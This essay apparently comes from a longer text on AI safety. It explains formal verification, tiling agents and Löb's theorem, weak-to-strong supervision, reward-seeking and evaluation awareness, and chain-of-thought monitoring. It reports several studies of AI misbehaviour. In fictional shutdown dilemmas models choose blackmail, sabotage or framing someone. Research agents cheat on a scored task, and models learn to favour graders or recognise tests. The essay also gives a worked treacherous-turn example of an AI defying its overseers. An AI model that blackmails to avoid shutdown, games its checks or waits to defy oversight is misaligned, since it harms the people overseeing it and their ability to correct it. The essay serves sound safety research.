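The divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the limit for 12 is about 28.3. Imagine a program that tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and launches a missile if it ever finds a number whose divisors add up to more than its limit. Nobody could have proved this program safe until November 2026, but now anyone can, because no such number exists.

The example also shows the gap in the argument from undecidability. No method works for all programs, but people can refuse to run any program that does not come with a proof of safety. It is easy to prove that a program will not run forever if it repeats a step 100 times and then stops, and programmers can stick to constructions of this kind. People who require proof will reject some programs that are in fact safe, as they would have rejected the missile program in October 2026, and will lose the use of those programs.

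So the theorems of Turing and Rice do not make provably safe AI impossible. A more practical obstacle is that developers do not build current AI from provable parts. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. For example, they showed that a network's output stays below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Those networks had 300 units each, while a large language model has many billions of weights. Nobody has a formula that defines "harmless" in terms of such a model's inputs and outputs.

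### Guaranteed safe AI

One response is to prove something about the network's output instead of the network itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI's plan or program meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the probability of breaking it is below some limit. This check doesn't require anyone to trust the AI that produced the plan, however strange that AI is.

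In an invented example, an AI programs an insulin pump for one night. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and too little glucose can kill. The specification requires the patient's glucose to stay at or above 4 units. According to the world model, the patient starts at 10 or higher, and each dose lowers the level by at most 3. The AI writes a program that gives no more than two doses. Since 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, the verifier accepts the program.

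The proof is correct, but the patient may still be in danger because the model it relies on leaves out exercise. If the patient has exercised that evening and each dose lowers their glucose by 4, the level falls to 2.

The specification is also incomplete. A program that never gives any insulin satisfies it, even as the patient's glucose climbs to a dangerous level. The designers can add an upper limit on glucose, but then they may notice that they have said nothing about infections or about a pump that wakes the patient every ten minutes. Medicine at least has agreed measurements. Harm is much harder to specify for an AI that negotiates contracts or advises a government, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

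A more capable AI makes both gaps more serious. If it searches through millions of plans for the highest-scoring one that passes the verifier, it will tend to find plans that exploit errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that building the world model is hard. They suggest that AI could help write it in a form that people can audit, and that the model should represent uncertainty about its own accuracy. However, a more cautious model leads the verifier to reject more plans. If the pump's designers allow for a patient whose glucose falls by 7 per dose, the verifier rejects even a single dose.

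Formal proofs now take far less work to produce. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and was 13 million lines long. With con-leche, an AI wrote both a useful program and the proof that it works, which is the kind of product that guaranteed safe AI requires.

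A proof checker is an ideal case for formal proof because it handles only symbols and "never accept a false statement" is a precise specification. Progress on systems that act in the physical world has been slower. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a program called Safeguarded AI, under Dalrymple, to develop the approach and try it on practical problems such as running a power grid. Nobody has yet produced a comparable guarantee for a general-purpose AI agent that deals with people and the open internet. For now, formal proof suits narrow machines whose surroundings engineers understand well, and software that AI systems might attack.

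### Approving a smarter successor

The AI systems that matter most may be designed by other AI systems or rewrite parts of themselves. In that case, an AI that behaves well gives lasting protection only if its successors also behave well. Before building a successor, it would have to confirm that the successor will pursue the same goal.

An agent that builds a more capable successor cannot approve it by listing the successor's future actions and checking each one, because by Vinge's principle it can't foresee the exact actions of something more capable than itself. It has to approve the way the successor chooses actions without knowing what they will be, as Deep Blue's programmers did with chess moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this a requirement for any theory of self-modifying agents in their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.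 The approval has to rest on general properties of the successor, such as "it acts only when it has proved that the action serves the goal".

"Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" calls a design "tiling" if an agent that has it would be content to pass it on, so that the design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. The paper shows that an agent that relies on proof has trouble approving a copy of itself.

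### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic, such as the theory an agent uses for its proofs. One would expect T to be able to vouch for itself, by proving "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" for any statement φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it usually can't:

**If T proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then T proves φ.**

So T can vouch only for those statements that it can prove anyway. The reasoning takes four steps:

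1. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable, then φ".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory can then prove that φ is not provable in T.
3. If T can't prove φ, adding "φ is false" creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

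Suppose an AI runs a factory with 1,000 buttons and presses a button only if it has proved in T that doing so is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It does not know which buttons the successor will press, so it reasons in general terms: "My successor will press a button only if T proves that pressing it is safe. Whatever T proves is true. So whatever my successor presses will be safe."

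The second sentence causes the trouble, because to use it the AI must prove in T, for each button, the statement "if T proves that this button is safe, then it is safe". Suppose button 413 blows up the factory. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement for button 413, then T also proves that button 413 is safe. T would then have proved something false, so the AI couldn't rely on it to run the factory. If T is sound, the AI can't complete the argument, and it must refuse to build a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

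An AI can get around this limit if each successor reasons from weaker assumptions than its parent. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. Each successor may be faster than its parent, but after ten generations the line reaches T and stops. Anyone vouching for con-leche faces a milder version of the same limit, so its guarantee has to assume that set theory is consistent.

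### Trust without proof

People trust calculators because they think the answers are very likely right, without having proved that they always are. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not carry over to this kind of probabilistic reasoning. An AI can be 99% sure that its successor's conclusions about buttons are right while also thinking that button 413 is probably dangerous, because it expects the successor to discover the danger and leave the button alone. Löb's argument gets from "if this statement is provable, then it is true" to a proof of the statement only because the "if" holds without exception.

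Armstrong did not show that any particular agent would trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up that task. It defines trust in terms of modification: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design trusts its own later self in this sense.

The same definition of trust applies between people and AI. If people could change an AI but saw no reason to, and their trust was justified, the alignment problem would be solved. An AI that trusts people in this sense does not want to interfere when they try to alter it or switch it off.

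Demski and colleagues study agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

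An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses to pay, since paying can now only cost it money. But before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45 on average. The ordinary agent would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss into one that pays, which means its design does not tile. The updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

### Two short theorems

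An agent's *policy* specifies what it will do in every situation it might observe. For each policy that includes self-modification, Demski and colleagues construct another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. Suppose a robot would rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it turns left at the next corner. Under the matching policy, it makes the same movements with the iron without rewiring itself, and then turns left anyway.

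The proof assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that two policies that lead to the same outward behavior have the same expected value. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because if agents received a million dollars for altering their own code, any sensible agent would do so, however good its code already was.

In UDT 1.1, the later version of Dai's theory, the agent compares whole policies and picks the best. The first theorem follows almost immediately. Every policy with self-modification has a matching policy without it that behaves the same way, so by policy fairness the two are worth the same. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. It might be indifferent, though, and the theorem does not rule out that it would then modify itself.

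Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying. If one calculation settles everything in advance, the agent never has to trust a later self's judgement. No real agent could do the calculation anyway. With only 100 possible situations and ten actions in each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ policies to compare.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, is closer to how a real agent would have to work, because it chooses one action at a time. But an agent using it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice. After the first press, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of it and tells the agent that the next press is the second. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

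Let p be the probability the agent assigns to pressing red on the other occasion. If it takes p as given, pressing red is worth 5p dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − p). Red is better when 5p > 10(1 − p), or p > ⅔. An agent with p = 0.8 expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red both times, as it thought likely, and gets $5. UDT 1.1 avoids this outcome because it compares all four combinations and chooses two greens, which pay the most.

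This agent would also modify itself if given the chance. If it could force its other choice to be green, it could press green now and be sure of $10. So UDT 1.0 does not tile in general.

The second theorem rules out such cases by assumption. It adds *policy coordination*, the assumption that if a policy as a whole is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy must look at least as good to the agent as the action it actually takes. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action. Policy fairness implies that the matching policy without self-modification is just as good overall. Policy coordination then implies that this policy's action in the same situation must look at least as good to the agent as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

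The theorem's conclusion that an agent trusts itself depends almost entirely on the assumption that the agent's choices do not interfere with each other. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They wanted the trust to follow from how the agent makes its decisions.

A third theorem gets closer. The agent knows that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but not what it will do later. But the theorem requires that each self-modification change only one later response and not trigger others. The agent must also be at least as optimistic about whatever action its rule will pick as it would be if it knew the action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that this assumption nearly breaks the Vingean requirement they set out to meet.

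### Learners that are unsure about logic

The third theorem also has the agent estimate its own estimates, which can lead to paradox. An example is the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the agent's probability is below 50% and it knows this exactly, it knows that the sentence is true and should be certain of it. If the probability is 50% or more and the agent knows this exactly, it knows that the sentence is false and should give it a probability of zero. Whatever probability the agent gives the sentence, knowing that probability exactly would require the agent to change it.

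Demski and colleagues therefore turn to logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Garrabrant's group pictures a market in which each mathematical statement has a price between $0 and $1. A share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the price serves as the learner's probability that the statement is true.

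A logical inductor is a learner that prices mathematical claims so that no polynomial-time trading program can make unlimited money from its prices while risking only a fixed amount. For example, suppose a share pays $1 if some far-off digit of π is odd, and the learner keeps pricing shares like this at 70 cents. Only about half of such digits are odd, so a simple program could make money without limit by selling shares in one claim after another. A logical inductor has to correct any mistake that leaves a pattern simple enough for such a program to find, but it doesn't have to be right about a particular digit before calculating it.

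Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a learner comes to trust its own future beliefs. If it is told that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it will now give that statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for an agent that requires proof.

The theory can also be used to study people and AI together, with one logical inductor standing for human thought and another, with more computing power, for an AI. We can then ask when the first would choose not to modify the second. If the slower inductor sees the faster one's predictions and later learns the answers, it has good reason to adopt the predictions that keep coming true. This is encouraging for questions that are eventually answered, but less so for those that never are, which may include whether a plan would have ended in disaster. The guarantees also hold only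 in the long run, which may be very long.

Updateless agents create a further problem because they rely on the judgement they would have made at the very start, when a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses what it has learned whenever doing so helps. Their example is a variant of the coin game in which the coin may be biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses the probability is 11/12, so it should refuse. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

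Researchers don't yet know how to make a logical inductor reason like this. Its beliefs change as it computes, even when it observes nothing new, so it isn't clear what should count as an observation. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions that they conjecture will be enough to prove a theorem, but they call the result they hope for "still woefully unrealistic".

Critics can object that even a perfect theorem of this kind would describe the wrong kind of system. Its agents have a goal, a set of probabilities and a rule for choosing the best action. A language model has trained weights, and nobody has shown that it contains any of the three in a form the theorems apply to. It may also behave like a different character from one conversation to the next.

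A defender can answer that the theorems are meant to identify which designs are stable, and that AI may come to resemble these agents more as companies train it to pursue goals over longer periods. That is possible, but Demski and colleagues offer no experiment that tests it, and they say tiling theorems are still far from useful as practical advice. Tiling also preserves an agent's goal whether or not it is the right one, so an agent whose goal is slightly wrong would pass every one of these tests and hand that goal to a successor better able to achieve it.

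## Training and testing a stronger system with weaker judges

Developers cannot prove that a language model is safe, so they train it to behave safely and test whether it does. Both depend on someone judging what the model does. If the model is more capable than its judges, they will misjudge some of what it does. How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

Suppose a teacher labels 10,000 statements as true or false and gets 2,000 of them wrong. If the mistakes follow no pattern, a student that already has a good sense of what is true can match 8,000 labels by answering truthfully. To match more, it would have to memorize the mistakes one by one, and if training stops before then, the student ends up more accurate than its teacher. But if all the mistakes come from one habit, such as calling confidently worded statements true, the student can match more labels by imitating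 the teacher, as the human simulator does in the vault problem.

When the teacher's mistakes are random, its labels only need to show which property the student should judge, such as truth, tone or length, because the student can already recognize each of these. People may likewise be able to point a model to a concept, such as secure code, that they cannot reliably apply themselves.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes a general pattern in which a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The most accurate teacher is therefore not always the best. A teacher who is right 75% of the time and errs at random could produce a better student than one who is right 85% of the time but has a simple bias.

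The student also needs to have learned the concept before the weak teacher starts training it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues mathematically that noise keeps a strong model without pre-training from finding the right answer, whereas pre-training starts it close enough to that answer to overcome the teacher's bias. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments consistent with this. When rewards were noisy or examples scarce, success depended mostly on what a model had learned before reinforcement learning began. Some models quickly got high scores with reasoning that did not support their answers, a sign that they were memorizing.

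### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023 a team at OpenAI tested the idea with a small language model in place of the human overseer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used base models from the GPT-4 family. Pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples.
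2. They trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student performs better than the labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues measured it as the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

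If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75 of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. The measure doesn't show how large the gap is. If the teacher scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that beats its teacher by one percentage point gets 0.5.

The team tried 22 sets of language questions, chess puzzles, and reward modeling, which here meant predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer.

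| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of a larger student | Remedy that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | More recovered | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more across small gaps | Less recovered | Going through models of intermediate size |
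| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | First training the student on chatbot conversations without ratings |

The student models outperformed their teacher models in almost every test, but the results were worst for reward modeling, the task most like judging an AI's conduct. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings alone will probably work badly for superhuman models.

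The confidence remedy also trains the student towards the answer it already rates more likely. Suppose the student gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the teacher labels it false. Ordinary training lowers the 70%, while the remedy adds a push in the opposite direction. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, and it would make a confidently wrong student more confident in its wrong answer.

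Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every example once. On language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

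Burns and colleagues warn that this last result may not apply to human teachers. Their student models had never been trained to predict small language models, but future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. Imitating the overseer could then be much easier than it was in the experiment.

They also point out that the GPT-4 models had already read people's correct answers to similar questions. A superhuman model's best knowledge may come from its own learning and appear in no human text, which could make it harder to draw out. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train vision models that had previously learned from pictures without category labels. The vision models still did much better than AlexNet.

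### Doing without the teacher

If the student already has the concept, developers might not need a teacher at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label examples themselves and then trained them on those labels. Their method starts with a few random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It looks for a set of labels with a high score

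U = αP − I,

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Without I, the method could get a high score by labeling everything "true". It counts as a contradiction if, for instance, two different answers to the same sum are both labeled correct.

This worked as well for spotting common misconceptions and checking school mathematics as training on correct answers did. The team also tested it on guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task at which models are much better than people. People were right about 60% of the time and the model 80%, the same as when it was trained on correct labels.

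The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the task indicated this preference.

A more serious failure occurs when something other than the truth stands out. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind, along with methods that train a model on easy questions in the hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. They gave models political statements from a fact-checking website and asked which were accurate. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and this misled many of the methods.

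The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be for someone looking for rare malicious code. They had further problems when the examples included questions without a definite answer, such as whether a political ideal is right. Combining methods helped only partly, and no method was reliable across the tests. The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct answers. For a question beyond human ability, an overseer would see a consistent set of labels but have no correct answers to check them against.

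In April 2026, nine AI agents achieved the highest score so far on a weak-to-strong task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chatbot answers and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum. After five days and about $18,000 of computing, the agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap.

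Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming results worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

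The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a service that scored them against the correct answers, which overseers of a superhuman system would not have. Some still cheated. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to ignore its teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. The 0.97 shows that a weak teacher's labels can be enough when somebody can check which training method works, but it doesn't show how to choose a method without that check.

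### Goal alignment and value alignment

Weak-to-strong experiments mostly measure whether a model answers correctly, but overseers also need to know how it will act. Pachocki calls an AI goal-aligned if it tries to achieve the goal it receives, which includes working out what people meant and knowing whose instructions come first. Value alignment means holding high-level principles and applying them sensibly when instructions are unclear or the situation is new.

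Suppose a company tells an agent to move some files by midnight, and the agent can meet the deadline only by using a colleague's password. An agent that moves the wrong files has failed at the goal, while one that uses the password may have understood the goal perfectly and still done something the company would not want. Pachocki acknowledges that the two kinds of alignment overlap, because an agent that cares about a goal has to consider the values behind it.

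Pachocki expects value alignment to matter more in the long run and thinks generalization is its main difficulty. Smarter models work with more abstract ideas, in settings less like their training, and they increasingly interact with other AI systems. Their values would have to hold whether or not they believe a person is watching.

He divides current training methods into two classes. Developers can reward good behavior during reinforcement learning, but they may fail to cover the right situations. They can also build on what a model learned in pre-training, for instance by writing documents that encourage good behavior or by drawing out a good character, as the persona selection model suggests. Later training on very hard goals may weaken this good behavior. Two experiments from earlier in 2026 are relevant to these weaknesses.

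### Teaching reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over the three scenarios.

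The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. This helped surprisingly little until the examples also explained why the AI chose as it did. The researchers then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The table shows the results and the amount of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
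|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples required less than a twentieth as much text as the larger set of dilemmas, even though advising a user in a chat is very different from acting alone with access to a company's email. The model trained on them also did best overall in a separate automated audit. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the trained model made unethical choices 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training.

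In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect. Two models that received identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

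Kutasov and colleagues also found that the gains survived reinforcement learning. But the tasks in that stage were meant to make the model harmless, so they did not test Pachocki's worry about very hard goals. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can behave well in training because it cares about the people it works for or because it has learned what its grader rewards. The two act alike as long as the grader rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

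The researchers used a harmless choice between two ways of writing the same step in Python: a for-loop or a more compact list comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks stating that graders reward comprehensions but the leadership of OpenAI, the developer, prefers for-loops. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote programs. The grader gap is the share of comprehensions in the first copy's programs minus the share in the second's.

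If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both forms, so even if reading a lot about comprehensions makes a model use them more, that alone should not create a gap.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during capability-focused reinforcement learning, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the articles contrasted two other authorities, such as users and the developer, the gap stayed near zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders, rather than to authority in general.

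The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task, much more than the early version's did.

To check that their measure works, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. The trained model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

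This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader, but weaker evidence about released products, because the o3 versions had no safety training. It also makes the results of *Teaching Claude Why* harder to interpret. A model could do well in the dilemmas and the audit either because it had learned good reasons or because it had learned what Anthropic's graders score highly. Training on advice and stories makes the second explanation less likely, since no grader scored the model on them. Measuring the grader gap before and after such training would test this more directly.

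### Why good test results may not carry over

A test covers only what a system can do at the time. A model that cannot break into a server will pass a test for break-ins, even if it would break in given the ability. If it later gains that ability, its earlier tests don't show whether it will use it.

*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses an AI that is punished for stealing. The AI might come to think stealing is wrong, or it might learn only to avoid stealing when somebody can punish it. Most children seem to learn the first lesson, and the writer Scott Alexander asks why an AI would not. Perhaps evolution has prepared children to treat punishment as a moral lesson. Nobody knows how far pre-training on human writing does the same for a model, but the grader-gap results suggest that long reinforcement learning can at least weaken the effect.

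Test results can also mislead because models often recognize tests. Companies measure this by looking for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning and for signs of suspicion in its internal activity.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.1 detected tests 22% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 58% of the time. Among 15 open models, larger ones detected tests more often. A summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness*, puts the rate of internal signs of suspicion at about 29% during the company's main behavioral tests. These rates come from different tests and measures, so they do not show a trend. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 recognized tests to a significant degree and did not always put this into words.

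A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently. Even if it does, recognizing 29% of tests would distort its average rate of misbehavior only a little. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of all tests but never in those it recognizes. Its rate in the other 71% is then 2%/0.71, or about 2.8%. But recognition is not spread evenly across tests. Mythos Preview's clearest written remarks about being tested came mostly in the most extreme scenarios, such as being told that a misaligned AI had stolen it. Overseers most need tests for such situations because they can't safely create them for real, but these tests are also the easiest to recognize.

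Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw no extreme misconduct in its early trials of Claude Opus 4.6, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. But the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further work.

### Whether small steps are enough

Some researchers hope to avoid a large capability gap by building more capable systems in small steps, with each system helping to train and check the next. Under Pachocki's plan, for example, OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and let confidence in safety limit how fast its systems grow.

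The first AIs to help with safety research would not need perfect values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith agrees that inhuman motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals with extreme force, but he thinks developers can avoid building such an AI. He worries less about systems of intermediate capability, which could already do much of the safety research.

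AI systems have begun to do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents reduced ten kinds of misconduct in other models. Existing tests could measure all ten, and the study did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks.

Burns and colleagues tested smaller steps by putting two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the final student. This clearly helped with chess puzzles, where a small gap between teacher and student had been much easier to cross than a large one. It helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with reward modeling. Smaller steps are useful when the problem is the size of the gap, but if the labels themselves measure the wrong thing, each model can pass the mistake on to the next.

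Even if every step went well in this sense, a later system might still make what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit if it defies its overseers successfully and loses 9 if it fails. If its chance of success is p, defiance is worth p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. Now suppose five generations face these same payoffs, with chances of success of 20%, 50%, 75%, 88% and 93%. The first four cooperate and the fifth defies its overseers, although it is only slightly more capable than the fourth. The overseers could not have predicted this from the first four generations' good behavior.

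This example assumes that every generation judges its chances correctly and waits for the right moment. Real systems make mistakes, and a model that overestimated its chances would give itself away while people could still stop it. Systems also get many opportunities to break small rules for small gains. The agents in the Hugging Face incident went beyond their task long before any AI could have overpowered its developers.

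OpenAI used the incident to build a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and the chance to go beyond what its instructions allow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 did so in 48% of runs without the usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the newer model received about half as many warnings for serious misconduct in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. It also cautions that observing no failures does not prove the model reliable, partly because the model may recognize tests. A clean record can also be luck, since a model that fails once in 100 runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure.

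Small steps therefore work best against failures that appear early in a mild form, such as carelessness, flattery and cheating on tasks. They offer much less protection against a system that waits to misbehave until it can succeed. Incidents can also show that earlier assessments were too optimistic. After several came to light in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low".

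Researchers can measure how well lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a forecaster learns from 12 weaker models which training data lead to which kinds of misconduct, then predicts the behavior of five stronger models trained on data it has not seen. Good forecasts would support moving to stronger models in small steps, for the kinds of failure studied. But none of the 17 models could have defeated its developers, so the forecasts could not cover misconduct that begins only when a system can defeat them.

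## Reading an AI's written reasoning and internal activity

A system that passes every test may have good aims, or it may be waiting for a better chance to pursue bad ones. To find out which, an overseer needs evidence about why the system acts as it does. One source is its chain of thought, which people can read, though the model may leave things out of it. Another is its internal activity, all the numbers its network computes while it works, which nobody can read without special tools.

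### Why models write down their reasoning

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that choose each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can't return to a lower one during the same pass. It can get back only through the text, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The model writes a token, then processes it from the bottom layer up when it chooses the next one.

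Suppose a network has 100 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. If a problem takes 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the model needs at least ten passes, so it has to carry intermediate results through the text at least nine times.

This argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. But pre-training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do, and Korbak and colleagues think people can usually follow the reasoning of current models.

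Training also gives models less incentive to disguise their reasoning than their answers. Graders reward answers that look helpful and harmless, but in the usual training of reasoning models, the reasoning affects the score only through the answer it helps produce. A model that plans to cheat on a programming test therefore gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

Models often write such plans down. Korbak and colleagues cite chains of thought that include "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor, usually another AI, can read the text and block an action or send it to a person for review. Chains of thought also help after something has gone wrong. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford notes that investigators had few other ways to piece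 together the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak and colleagues note that a model might reveal its plans because it needs to write out its reasoning to complete the task, or merely because it tends to. The first reason is more reliable for an overseer, because a tendency can disappear. If a model could do a task without writing, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that it has no bad intentions. Even on a hard task, it might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Some dangerous actions, such as deleting hospital records that the agent already has permission to edit, need hardly any reasoning.

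### The 2025 position paper

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, including Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They discuss monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell what the model is doing, and why, from its reasoning or activity. They call it a fragile opportunity and describe several ways it could be lost.

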